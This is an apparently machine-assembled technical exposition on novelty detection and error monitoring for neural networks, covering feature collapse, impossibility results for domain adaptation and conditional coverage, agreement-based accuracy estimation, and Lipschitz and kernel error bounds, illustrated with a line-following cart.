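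A plain density score can be computed without knowing p_out, but it implicitly assumes that novel inputs are spread evenly. If they are, it ranks inputs in the same order as g(x). However, what counts as even depends on the coordinates. An engineer who measures density in x assumes that novel inputs are uniform in x, while one who measures it in x⁴ assumes that they are uniform in x⁴, which puts most of them close to x = 1. Ranking low values of x as novel gives an AUROC of 0.67 if the first engineer is right and 0.33 if the second is.

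Le Lan and Dinh recommend making the assumption explicit by choosing a background distribution for p_out. This could be a blurred version of the training distribution, the distribution implied by a file compressor, or a broad collection of images that includes the familiar ones. Any of these may poorly match what the cart will meet, but engineers can discuss the assumption once it is stated.

### What is left in a network's features

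Measuring distance in a network's features is also a choice of coordinates, but the features usually don't contain enough information to reconstruct the image. ResNet-18, a common network, reduces an image of about 150,000 numbers to 512 features. If a familiar image and a novel one have the same features, any score computed from those features will be the same for both.

Li and colleagues, who argued that novelty detectors answer the wrong questions, tried to measure how often this happens. They used four networks trained on ImageNet to compute features for familiar and novel images. Then they trained a linear classifier on those features to separate the two groups and tested it on held-out images. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from novel images that a real monitor would not have, and they call one minus its AUROC the irreducible error.

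That name is a little too strong, because the oracle's error estimates the overlap between novel and familiar features but doesn't set a lower limit on the error of every possible score. If novel features formed a ring around the familiar ones, no linear classifier could separate them well, but distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. The oracle's error is still informative. The oracle had clear trouble with the harder collections of novel images, and none of the scores that Li and colleagues tested matched it on new classes chosen to resemble ImageNet.

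Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Its task hadn't required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Every dog was also a prediction error, because the network had no "dog" class.

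Very large networks reduce the overlap only slowly. DINOv2 ViT-G/14, an image model pretrained on internet-scale data, still had an irreducible error of over 5% on the new classes that resemble ImageNet's. This means the oracle using that model's features misranks more than one in twenty pairs of a familiar and a novel image.

The second problem is that a network may have the right features among many irrelevant ones. Suppose a monitor uses 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and novel images differ from familiar ones by a shift of 3 in a single feature. The AUROC is 0.97 when distance is measured in that feature alone, but falls to about 0.67 when it is measured in all 100, because random variation in the other 99 obscures the shift.

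Li and colleagues measured this effect by using the novel images to select the most useful directions in feature space. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one novel collection made detection worse on others. As with densities, the best coordinates depend on the novel inputs.

The Mahalanobis distance also uses its own coordinates, because it rescales the features by their spread in the training data. As Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured spread with an equal spread in all directions, the underlying Gaussian model described familiar images less well but got steadily better at detecting novel ones.

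### Confidence on novel inputs

Confidence scores depend on the same features, so they can't separate images that those features don't distinguish. They also measure uncertainty about the label, which is why they flagged ambiguous ImageNet pictures as novel. Classifiers often assign high confidence to novel images, too. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet networks with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, four scores based on the networks' outputs accepted over 60% of the novel ones. On photographs of striped patterns, confidence scores did about as well as chance.

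The rates were even higher for text. BART, a language model, had been trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The same kind of threshold on its confidence scores accepted over 95% of the sentence pairs from a second collection, SNLI, so it almost completely failed to detect the new distribution. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have classified many of those pairs correctly, and the figure does not measure how many errors a monitor would have missed.

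*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) gives a theoretical reason why a classifier's confidence can fail far from the training data. It studies classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions, and within each region the raw score for each class is a linear function of the input. If one input feature increases without limit while the others stay fixed, the input moves along a straight line. The line can't return to a convex region after leaving it, so the input eventually stays in one region. There the score with the largest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin, and the probability of its class approaches 1.

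The proof assumes that every class score in that final region depends on the number being increased, and certainty about a single class also requires that no two slopes are equal. Ulmer and Cinà extended the result to groups of networks and to several measures of uncertainty, including entropy and mutual information, which all settle at a fixed value as the input moves away. They conclude that such methods can't reliably detect novel inputs.

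But the fixed value can be high. Suppose two of three networks become certain of class A and the third becomes certain of class B. The average probability of A then stays at two thirds and the entropy at 0.92 bits, which might well be enough to flag the input. The theorem shows that uncertainty stops growing with distance, but whether it levels off high enough to be useful depends on how much the networks disagree. In Ulmer and Cinà's plots, the large areas of constant certainty were less apparent for a group of networks trained to be diverse.

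The theorem also covers only classifiers. The cart's network outputs an estimate in metres, which can keep growing linearly as the input moves. If three versions of the network have slopes of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 in some direction, the gap between their highest and lowest estimates grows by 0.2 m for every unit the input moves in that direction.

The limit of an infinitely large input matters less for images, because pixel values have a maximum. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, asked why confidence detects novel images so well, with AUROCs between 75% and 99% on common benchmarks. More elaborate methods typically added only 1 to 5 points. They argue that a deep network filters for the features that distinguish its classes. A novel image usually lacks those features or has them in unusual combinations, so it produces weak or unfamiliar activity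 in the last layer, which lowers confidence.

Pearce and colleagues also found that when confidence failed, overlap between familiar and novel images in the last layer contributed more than extrapolation to extreme values. This agrees with the aeroplane, cat and truck example and suggests that Ulmer and Cinà's theorem describes a smaller part of the problem for ordinary photographs than for measurements without an upper limit.

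### Why epistemic uncertainty shrinks

A novelty score based on epistemic uncertainty rather than confidence can still fall towards zero where there are no data. For example, suppose a model has a single unknown slope w, with y = wx plus noise of variance σ². After N training examples whose squared inputs average 1, the variance of the estimated slope is σ²/N, and the resulting variance of the prediction at x is x²σ²/N. At x = 10, this is σ² after 100 examples and 0.01σ² after 10,000, even if no example is near 10. Under the model's assumption that the same slope applies everywhere, every example is evidence about the slope at x = 10.

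As examples accumulate, the contrast between near and far inputs almost disappears from the total uncertainty, which includes the noise. After 100 examples, the total variance is 1.01σ² at x = 1 and 2σ² at x = 10. After 10,000, it is 1.0001σ² and 1.01σ². The epistemic part is still 100 times as large at x = 10, so a score that isolated it perfectly would still rank the inputs correctly, but estimates from real networks are seldom that precise.

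As Young's example of summer and snow showed, a more flexible model can stay uncertain away from its data. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a Gaussian process, a model in which each training example mainly informs predictions about nearby inputs. The paper compares two approximations of the process, trained on data with a gap. The first, which used a fixed number of features, was very uncertain in the gap when trained on 1,000 examples, but with a million it was as certain there as next to the data. The second kept the flexibility of the full process and remained uncertain in the gap with both training sets.

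Whether an input is novel depends on what counts as "nearby". Distance between raw images means little, so van Amersfoort and colleagues measured distance in a network's features, where novel images may coincide with familiar ones, a problem they call feature collapse. In the type of model they studied, training encourages this because part of the objective improves when the features of different inputs move closer together.

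### Keeping or discarding information

One remedy is to limit how much the network may distort distances. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes the two conditions that this combines, sensitivity and smoothness. If d is the distance between two inputs and D the distance between their features, the network must satisfy

K_L × d ≤ D ≤ K_U × d

for fixed positive constants K_L and K_U. The lower limit (sensitivity) prevents different inputs from collapsing onto the same features, and the upper limit (smoothness) is a Lipschitz condition.

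van Amersfoort and colleagues tested this on a model trained on CIFAR-10 that had to recognise house numbers as novel. Without the constraint, its AUROC was 0.498, no better than chance, and with it the figure was 0.959. A second model improved from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained models also used a different network architecture, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain. It also has a cost for someone who wants to catch errors. The lower limit applies to every change in the image, including changes in the sky above the yard that have nothing to do with the cart's offset.

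Without such a constraint, what a network keeps depends on its task. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) proved an idealised version of this for training sets from a single domain, such as satellite pictures or tissue slides. They assume that an image consists of independent class features and domain features, and that the best representation predicts the class while keeping as little other information as possible. Since all training images come from one domain, domain information does not help predict the class, so the best representation contains none. For example, a classifier of real dinosaurs might accept a purple cartoon one, because colour never helped to distinguish the classes in training.

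Real networks need not compress this far, and the experiments suggest that they don't. The table gives the percentage of novel images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, averaged over ten single-domain collections. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained network on each collection.

| Score | New classes from the same domain | Images from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
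| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, network's own features | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, general-purpose features | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| General-purpose features first, then the network's own | 64.3% | 2.5% |

Accepting 38.9% of images from other domains is a poor result, given that these included handwritten digits shown to a classifier of tissue slides. But the Mahalanobis distance accepted far fewer, so the network's features must have retained much information about the domain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this information directly.

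The general-purpose features came from a DINOv2 model without further training. They nearly always detected a change of domain but were worst at recognising new classes within the same domain. The combination in the last row first rejects images that are far from the training set in the general-purpose features, then applies the usual score to the rest. It kept most of the advantages of both methods, but it depends on a training set with few odd images. In a collection of rock photographs, excluded from the averages, odd training images such as a marble countertop loosened the first threshold so much that the combination still accepted 52.5% of images from other domains.

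Features learned without labels can fail in the opposite way. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, apply the same kind of proof to networks that learn from a substitute task, such as recognising two altered copies of one picture. If the task requires no information about the label, the best representation contains none, and no score based on it can detect a new class. They tested this by withholding a quarter of the classes during training and using them as novel inputs. For facial expressions, an ordinary classifier's confidence had an AUROC of 70.8%, compared with 52% and 55% for two distance scores on label-free features. Those features could identify a face without recording its expression. Label-free features did decently on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where classes look less alike.

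### When the discarded information does not matter

A defender of feature-based monitors can reply that much of this criticism concerns detecting new distributions, whereas it may be right for an error monitor to ignore whatever the network ignores. The network computes its prediction from its features, so two images with the same features always get the same prediction. If the correct answer also depends on the image only through those features, then so does the conditional error rate η(x). Novelty in anything else, such as snow beside the track, would then give the engineers no information about errors and would only cause needless stops.

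Li and colleagues support this reply with a different argument. They point out that designers build networks whose outputs stay the same under harmless changes, so using those outputs to detect such changes works against the design. They also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about a chosen set of outliers. This improved its detection of most new classes but lowered its accuracy on images with covariate shift by over 10%.

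In robotics, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) proposes using a robot controller's internal representation to estimate how far a task has progressed, and treating that estimate, rather than feature density, as the signal of failure.

Since the best score varies from network to network, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which scores would work well on a new network from eight measurements of its features, such as how tightly each class clusters. When they applied predictions learned from one convolutional network to another, the gap between the best score on the predicted shortlist and the best of all 22 scores was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice. This comparison favors the method, because it uses only the best result from a shortlist of about eight scores. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the gap was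 36% smaller for mild and moderate shifts and 65% smaller for severe ones. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones.

The defender's reply fails when the correct answer depends on something the features leave out. This happened with the dogs, whose features matched those of cats even though the correct answer was different. It could also happen with the cart. If its network has learned to find any long, pale stripe on dark ground, a tyre track filled with snow may produce the same features as the painted line. The estimate would then be wrong, but the features would look normal. General-purpose features might show that the picture is new, but they might also do so for every other picture taken in the snow, including those in which the line is plainly visible and the estimate is correct.

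## Why a novel input need not be a wrong prediction

Even if the cart had a detector that recognised every snowy picture as new, the engineers would still need to know whether the network's estimates were wrong in snow. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, treat detection as a decision separate from the prediction task, so an alarm means only that the output may be unreliable. They note that without assumptions, a model's outputs on out-of-distribution inputs can be arbitrarily bad. The outputs can also be accurate, and no amount of training data can show which they are.

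### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose all training images show summer and all images in service show snow, so the supports don't overlap. Two worlds could then share the same training images and offsets, snowy images and trained network, but differ in the true offsets for the snowy images. In the first world, every true offset equals the network's estimate, so the error rate in service is 0. In the second, every true offset is one metre to the right of the estimate, perhaps because the camera mount sags in the cold, so the error rate is 1.

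Everything the engineers can compute without new labels is identical in both worlds, including input density, distance in feature space, confidence and the disagreement between several networks. Any procedure for estimating the error rate must therefore give the same answer ê in both. Its two mistakes add up to

|ê − 0| + |1 − ê| = 1

so at least one of them is ½ or more. If the procedure makes random choices, the same holds for its average mistakes. More summer data or more unlabelled snow would not help, and neither would a better novelty score. Always answering ½ does as well in the worst case as any procedure can.

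The uncertainty shrinks if only some of the images are novel. If 10% of images show snow and the network errs on 5% of the rest, the overall error rate lies between 4.5% and 14.5%, and an estimate of 9.5% is off by at most five percentage points. But without labels, the engineers still can't tell which snowy images the network gets wrong, so they don't know which ones to reject.

A guarantee about prediction error on novel inputs has to drop one of the proof's premises. If the Lipschitz constant of the true offset is bounded, the offset cannot change much between a training image and a new image close to it. If the density ratio between service and training images is bounded, every kind of image met in service also occurs in training, and under covariate shift the training labels still apply. Other bounds assume that a single function in the hypothesis class fits both summer and winter images.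 Labelled winter images distinguish the two worlds directly.

Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, says that out-of-distribution generalization is unsolvable in general without assumptions about the task. The difficulty is finding assumptions that are strong enough to be useful but still roughly true of real problems.

### Plausible assumptions that are not enough

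*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions that might let a learner succeed on a test distribution when it has labelled training examples but only unlabelled test inputs. The first is covariate shift. The second is that the input distributions are similar, meaning that P_X and Q_X give nearly the same probability to any region where two functions in the hypothesis class disagree. The third is that the class contains a jointly good predictor, a single function with a low error rate on both distributions.

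| Assumptions | Enough to guarantee success? |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift and similar input distributions | No |
| Covariate shift and a jointly good predictor | No |
| Similar input distributions and a jointly good predictor | Yes |

Covariate shift therefore adds nothing in the worst case, although much work on changing distributions starts from it.

The main construction can be illustrated with 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line. The training distribution P_X is uniform over the 1,000 odd-numbered points, and the test distribution Q_X is uniform over the 1,000 even-numbered ones. The hypothesis class consists of rules of the form "1 below t, 0 above". Any two such rules disagree only on an interval, and because the training and test points alternate, the probabilities that P_X and Q_X assign to an interval never differ by more than 0.1 percentage points. All training labels are 0. The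 test labels are either all 0 or all 1, and the covariate shift assumption holds in both cases because no point occurs in both distributions. The learner receives the same data either way, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 1.

Every test input here is closer to some training input than any two training inputs are to each other, so a novelty score based on distance would be low for all of them. But when the test labels are all 1, no rule in the class does well on both the training and test distributions. Assuming that such a rule exists would therefore exclude this case.

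If training and test inputs may have different distributions, knowing that some predictor does well on both isn't enough to identify it. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and label 1 elsewhere. The test inputs all lie above 0.99, between training points. If the test labels are all 1, the rule that always predicts 1 makes no test errors and errs on 2% of training inputs. If the test labels are all 0, the rule that predicts 1 below 0.97 and 0 above it makes no test errors and errs on 1% of training inputs. The training data and test inputs are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to determine which rule does well on both.

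A common remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to training examples in regions where test inputs are frequent. In this example, reweighting selects the rule that always predicts 1, because the training labels above 0.99 are 1. Ordinary training selects the rule that switches at 0.97, which has fewer training errors. Each rule labels every test input correctly in one case and incorrectly in the other.

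Disjoint supports make these proofs simple, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that a tiny overlap would change little. Suppose the even-numbered points together had one millionth of the training probability. A sample of 10,000 training examples would contain none of them 99% of the time. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner later showed that even under much stronger assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Most of those examples can be unlabelled, which makes them cheaper to collect.

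Some engineers instead train a network so that its features have the same distribution in training and in service. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which this fails even though the error rate on training data is low. The cart's network, for instance, might assign the same features to a summer image with the line on the left and a snowy image with the line on the right. If left and right are equally common, the two feature distributions match exactly, but the network predicts the wrong side in snow.

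### Measuring accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating how well an existing classifier does is, in general, no easier than learning a good one. Someone who knows the full training distribution P, including labels, and the test inputs' distribution Q_X can work out the test accuracy of every possible classifier if and only if the assumptions leave just one possible relation between inputs and labels under Q.

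If only one relation between inputs and labels is possible, averaging over the inputs gives the error rate. For the converse, suppose two relations remain possible, and that for some inputs label 1 has a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.6 under the second. A classifier that answers 0 on those inputs is wrong 90% of the time under the first relation and 60% under the second. If a classifier gives the answer that is more often wrong under the first relation than under the second wherever the two differ, its overall error rate is higher under the first, and the available data can't show which relation holds. By the theorem, a method able to measure any classifier's accuracy would therefore need enough information to construct the best classifier. Some accuracies may still be knowable, because the differences may cancel out for other classifiers.

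The problem arises even when every test input is familiar. Garg and colleagues compare covariate shift with label shift, in which the classes become more or less common but the images within each class stay the same. Suppose a classifier predicts whether a picture contains a painted line. Half of the training pictures contain one, but in a fifth of those the line is so worn that the picture looks just like one without a line. The classifier predicts "line" whenever a stripe is visible, so it misses the worn lines and is wrong on 10% of all pictures.

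The share of pictures that show no stripe rises from 60% in training to 80% in service. The engineers would see the same pictures under covariate shift as under label shift, but the error rates would differ. Under covariate shift, one in six pictures without a stripe still contains a worn line, so the error rate rises to 13.3%. Under label shift, pictures without a stripe are more common because the cart meets fewer lines. Only a quarter of pictures now contain a line, and a fifth of those lines are worn, so the error rate falls to 5%.

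Garg and colleagues nevertheless proposed a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar test images below it equals the classifier's error rate on those images. It then estimates the error rate on new images as the share that fall below the same threshold. With one version of the method, the estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points for natural shifts of ImageNet and 2.7 points for satellite images.

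The method was less accurate on new varieties of known classes. On four datasets, its average error was 4 to 10 points on familiar varieties and 7 to 18 points on new ones. The other methods tested did even worse on the new varieties.

### The limit for single inputs

Even without a shift, labelled data can't support an informative guarantee for every input unless the distribution meets some further condition. Conformal prediction is the standard way to get a guarantee on average. In the simplest version, engineers take 1,000 labelled images that the network wasn't trained on, compute the gap between the estimate and the true offset for each, and find the 901st smallest gap. If that gap is 0.5 m, their prediction for a new image x is the interval from f(x) − 0.5 to f(x) + 0.5. When the new image comes from the same distribution, intervals made this way contain the true offset at least 90%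 of the time, whatever that distribution is.

That 90% is an average over images. In the earlier example, the interval contains the true offset for 82% of loading bay images and 98% of open yard images. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but never for those under 25.

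Under a stronger guarantee, the predicted set would contain the true answer with 90% probability for each individual image. Building on work by Lei and Wasserman, Vovk (2012) proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that a method can meet this guarantee for every distribution only if its predictions are useless. With at least 90% probability, the set of offsets it predicts has infinite length. For a classifier with ten classes, the predicted set contains at least nine of them on average.

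The proof again compares two worlds. In the first, an image x has a neighbourhood so small that it holds one billionth of the probability, so a sample of 100,000 labelled images will miss it 99.99% of the time. The second world is identical except that the true offset inside this neighbourhood is one kilometre. The method must still cover the truth there 90% of the time, but its data almost always look the same in both worlds. In the first world, its prediction for x must therefore also include one kilometre about 90% of the time. The same argument applies to any other offset.

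The same limit applies to monitors. Suppose that, for every possible distribution, a monitor has at most a 1% chance of accepting any image x whose error rate η(x) is above 5%. Under another distribution, every estimate in a tiny neighbourhood of x could be wrong. The monitor must almost always reject x under that distribution, so it must also almost always reject x under the original distribution, however good the network is.

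Vovk's theorem does not apply to inputs that have a positive probability of recurring exactly. Digital images technically qualify for this exception, because there are only finitely many of them, but the exception is useful only if the same image appears many times in the labelled data. Estimating just the mean or median label at each input, instead of a full interval, doesn't avoid the problem either. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for both.

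As a compromise, Barber and colleagues tried to guarantee 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the images. Intervals with 99% coverage overall achieve this, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would amount to at most 10% of it. But Barber and colleagues proved that no method does essentially better than this crude solution. For groups that make up 1% of the images, it would require 99.9% coverage overall, which could make the intervals very wide.

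Guarantees are much easier to obtain for groups named in advance. The engineers can compute one interval from bay images and another from yard images, and each has its own 90% guarantee. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists this among several ways to partly avoid the impossibility. But somebody has to choose the groups, and each needs labelled data, such as labelled images of snow for a snow group.

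### Regular patterns in natural shifts

The proofs allow the truth to change in any way, but real shifts often follow a pattern. Miller and colleagues compared many classifiers and found that on several shifted collections, accuracy on familiar images predicts accuracy on new ones almost perfectly. The relation is a straight line on the probit scale, which replaces a percentage with the point on a standard Gaussian that has that percentage of the probability below it. However, fitting the line requires labels from the new collection.

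In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured how often two neural networks choose the same class for an image, which requires no labels. When networks' accuracy on shifted data was a linear function of their accuracy on the original data, agreement between networks followed nearly the same line. Engineers can then fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy on the shifted data without labeling it.

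For ImageNetV2, a newer collection made to resemble ImageNet, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. If a network has 76% accuracy on ImageNet, the probit of its accuracy is 0.706. The line maps this to 0.412, or 66% accuracy on the new collection. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 64%.

The table shows how well straight lines fit on several collections (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit) and the average error of a refined version of the method.

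| New images | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Average mistake, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a recreation of CIFAR-10's test set | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 |
| Satellite pictures | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 |

The method fails on the last two collections, but engineers could have predicted this because agreement does not follow a line there either. This check is useful, but it can't guarantee that the method will work, because changing the labels of the new images would change every accuracy without changing any agreement. The method also needs at least three networks, though these can be versions saved during a single training run. The two lines matched closely only for neural networks.

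*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader test, comparing ten ways of predicting accuracy on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted collections. A method succeeded on a collection if its ranking of the models had a rank correlation above 0.7 with their ranking by actual accuracy. Agreement succeeded on 20 of the 29 collections. Its correlation was 0.996 on ImageNetV2, but 0.162 on a collection of celebrity portraits and −0.637 on Camelyon17, where the models it ranked higher tended to be less accurate.

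In the portrait dataset, most blond people in the training set were women and most dark-haired people were men, while the test images were of blond men. Yu and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate blond hair with women and so confidently classify these men as not blond. Models that have learned the same shortcut will also tend to agree when they are wrong. By contrast, nine of the ten methods succeeded on NICO++, where the backgrounds change a lot but the relation between image and label changes relatively little. Here, the images' unfamiliarity seems to matter less than whether that relation has changed.

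Agreement between two networks can predict their accuracy perfectly without showing which predictions are wrong. Suppose networks A and B classify 100 images. Both give the same wrong answer on 10 of them, A alone is wrong on another 10, and B alone is wrong on a further 10. They disagree on 20 images, and each gets 20 wrong. But a monitor that rejected A's answer whenever the two disagreed would catch only half of A's 20 errors, and half of the answers it rejected would be correct. The disagreement rate still equals A's error rate because there are as many missed errors as false alarms. Garg and colleagues explain their confidence threshold in the same way, as balancing wrong predictions above the threshold against correct ones below it.

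In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, along with altered versions of each, and measured how consistent the answers to each question were. Rejecting the least consistent 10% of cases caught 40% of the errors, 3.9 times as many as random rejection would, and lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. The other 60% of errors passed the filter. In 78% of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question, so even requiring perfect consistency would have removed few of them.

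A second model would not have exposed all of these errors either. The two models shared 159 consistent errors on the questions they had in common, about 3.5 times as many as expected if they had failed independently.

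## Bounding error by distance from the training data

A limit on how fast the truth can change rules out many of the worlds that the impossibility proofs rely on. If the network's estimate can't change too fast either, distance from the training data, one of the simplest novelty scores, limits the prediction error itself. (The earlier assumption that novel inputs keep a fixed distance from familiar ones only helped to recognise them.)

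### From slopes to an alarm distance

Write g(x) for the true offset that goes with image x, and suppose for now that there is exactly one. Let L_f and L_g be Lipschitz constants of the network f and the truth g. Take a training image x′ at distance d from x, and let e be the network's error on it. Then

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − g(x′)| + |g(x′) − g(x)|

The three terms on the right are at most L_f·d, e and L_g·d, so the error at x is at most e + (L_f + L_g)·d.

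Suppose the network is off by at most e = 0.1 m on every training image, and L_f + L_g = 0.05 m per unit of distance. The bound then reaches the cart's tolerance of 0.5 m at d = 8. A monitor that rejects every image more than 8 units from the nearest training image satisfies the perception contract on everything it accepts, though it may also reject many images the network gets right. Every snowy estimate could still be a metre off, but only if the snowy images are at least 18 units from the training set.

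Training labels usually contain some measurement error. If each label is within ε of the true offset, the gap between the estimate and the label may understate e by up to ε, so the bound becomes

measured gap + ε + (L_f + L_g)·d

With ε = 0.05 m, the alarm distance falls from 8 to 7. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) gives the simple version of the bound, 2L·d + ε, for a network that reproduces its training labels exactly and has the same Lipschitz constant L as the true function.

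The nearest training image does not always give the smallest bound. Suppose the error can grow by at most 0.05 m per unit of distance. If the network was off by 0.4 m on an image 1 unit away and by 0.1 m on one 3 units away, the two bounds are 0.45 m and 0.25 m. A monitor should therefore take the smallest bound over all training images, which requires the network's error on each image as well as its distance.

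The engineers can also bound the error without L_f, because they can compute f(x) and only need to bound g(x). Suppose L_g = 0.02 and a training image 8 units away has a true offset of 0.30 m. The true offset at x then lies between 0.14 m and 0.46 m. If the network estimates 0.35 m, its error is at most 0.21 m. The same reasoning underlies *Lipschitz interpolation*, which makes its own predictions from such limits.

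L_f is the easier of the two constants to bound. Anyone with the weights of a ReLU network can calculate the largest factor by which each layer can multiply the distance between two inputs, and the product of those factors is an upper limit on L_f. For example, three layers with factors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a limit of 0.03. Ataei and colleagues rescale the weights during training to keep this product at a chosen value.

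L_g depends on the yard and the camera, so the engineers cannot find it by inspecting the network. Suppose L_f is 0.03 and they believe that L_g is 0.02, but it is actually 0.10. At their alarm distance of 8, the bound is then 0.1 + 0.13 × 8 = 1.14 m instead of 0.5 m. To keep the bound at 0.5 m, they should have set the alarm at about 3. The monitor's scores would be the same for either value of L_g.

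### The kernel version

Gaussian processes have a similar guarantee that combines all the training points. It is built from a kernel k(x, x′), a formula for how similar two inputs are. A common choice is exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which is 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With one input fixed, this kernel is a bump centred on that input.

Weighted sums of such bumps, and the limits of these sums, make up the kernel's function space, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Every function g in this space has a norm ‖g‖, which is larger when g has larger values or changes more abruptly. The space also has an inner product, written ⟨ , ⟩. The inner product of g with the bump k_x centred at x is g(x).

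Suppose training supplies the exact values of g at the inputs x₁ to x_n. A Gaussian process predicts a weighted sum of those values, m(x) = Σ w_i(x) g(x_i), with weights that depend only on the inputs. Since every value of g is an inner product,

g(x) − m(x) = ⟨g, k_x − Σ w_i(x) k_{x_i}⟩

An inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms, so

|g(x) − m(x)| ≤ ‖g‖ · σ(x)

Here σ(x) is the norm of k_x − Σ w_i(x) k_{x_i}, the part of the bump at x that a weighted sum of the bumps at the training inputs can't reproduce. It is also the posterior standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty in the Gaussian process's prediction at x. *Kernel-based Approximation Methods for Generalized Interpolations* (2017) notes that it equals the "power function" that approximation theorists already used. σ(x) doesn't depend on the labels, so it is a pure novelty score, and multiplying it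 by the norm of the true function gives a bound on the error.

For example, with the kernel above and a single training point at x = 0, the posterior standard deviation is √(1 − exp(−x²)). If the true function is a bump centred at 1, which has norm 1, its value at the training point is 0.61 and the prediction is 0.61 × exp(−x²/2).

| x | Truth | Prediction | Error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
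| 1 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.99 |

The bound levels off at 1, whereas the Lipschitz bound keeps growing with distance. It levels off because a limit on the norm restricts how large the function can be as well as how steep.

If each label may be wrong by up to ε, the prediction can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. At x = 1 the only weight is 0.61, so an ε of 0.1 adds 0.06 to the bound. *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise* (2020) gives guarantees for this kind of noise. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) instead assumes a limit on the total squared noise. For random noise, *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) gives bounds that hold at all inputs at once with high probability. All three papers require an upper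 limit on the norm of the true function.

They also need the truth to belong to the kernel's function space. If it lies outside, but within ρ of some function h in the space, applying the argument to h gives

‖h‖ · σ(x) + ρ · (1 + Σ |w_i(x)|)

In the one-point example with ρ = 0.05, the extra term at x = 1 is only 0.08. But a closer approximation h may have a much larger norm. This kernel's space contains only extremely smooth functions, so a true function with a sharp corner lies outside it, and ‖h‖ grows without limit as ρ shrinks.

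A kernel that is too wide causes the same problem, but it is harder to notice. Suppose an engineer doubles the width of the bumps but still assumes a norm of 1. At x = 0.5, the bound is then 0.25, but the actual error is 0.29. The assumption was false because the true function has no finite norm in the wider kernel's space, but the engineer cannot tell this from the single training point.

### Keeping the robot near its data

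When a controller uses the network's estimates, their errors affect which images come next. The estimates are reliable only near the training data, and the cart stays there only if the estimates are good. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, showed how to resolve this circular dependence for a robot whose motion follows known linear equations.

Let E be the largest perception error during a run, and D the farthest that the robot gets from the states in its training data. (A state here is a position, or a position with a speed.) The argument combines two inequalities:

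E ≤ R + S·D

D ≤ n + φ·E

R is the largest error on the training data, and S limits how fast the error grows with distance from it. Even with perfect perception the robot would stray by n. The sensitivity φ is the largest displacement that perception errors of up to one metre can cause. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives, as long as S·φ is below 1,

E ≤ (R + S·n) / (1 − S·φ)

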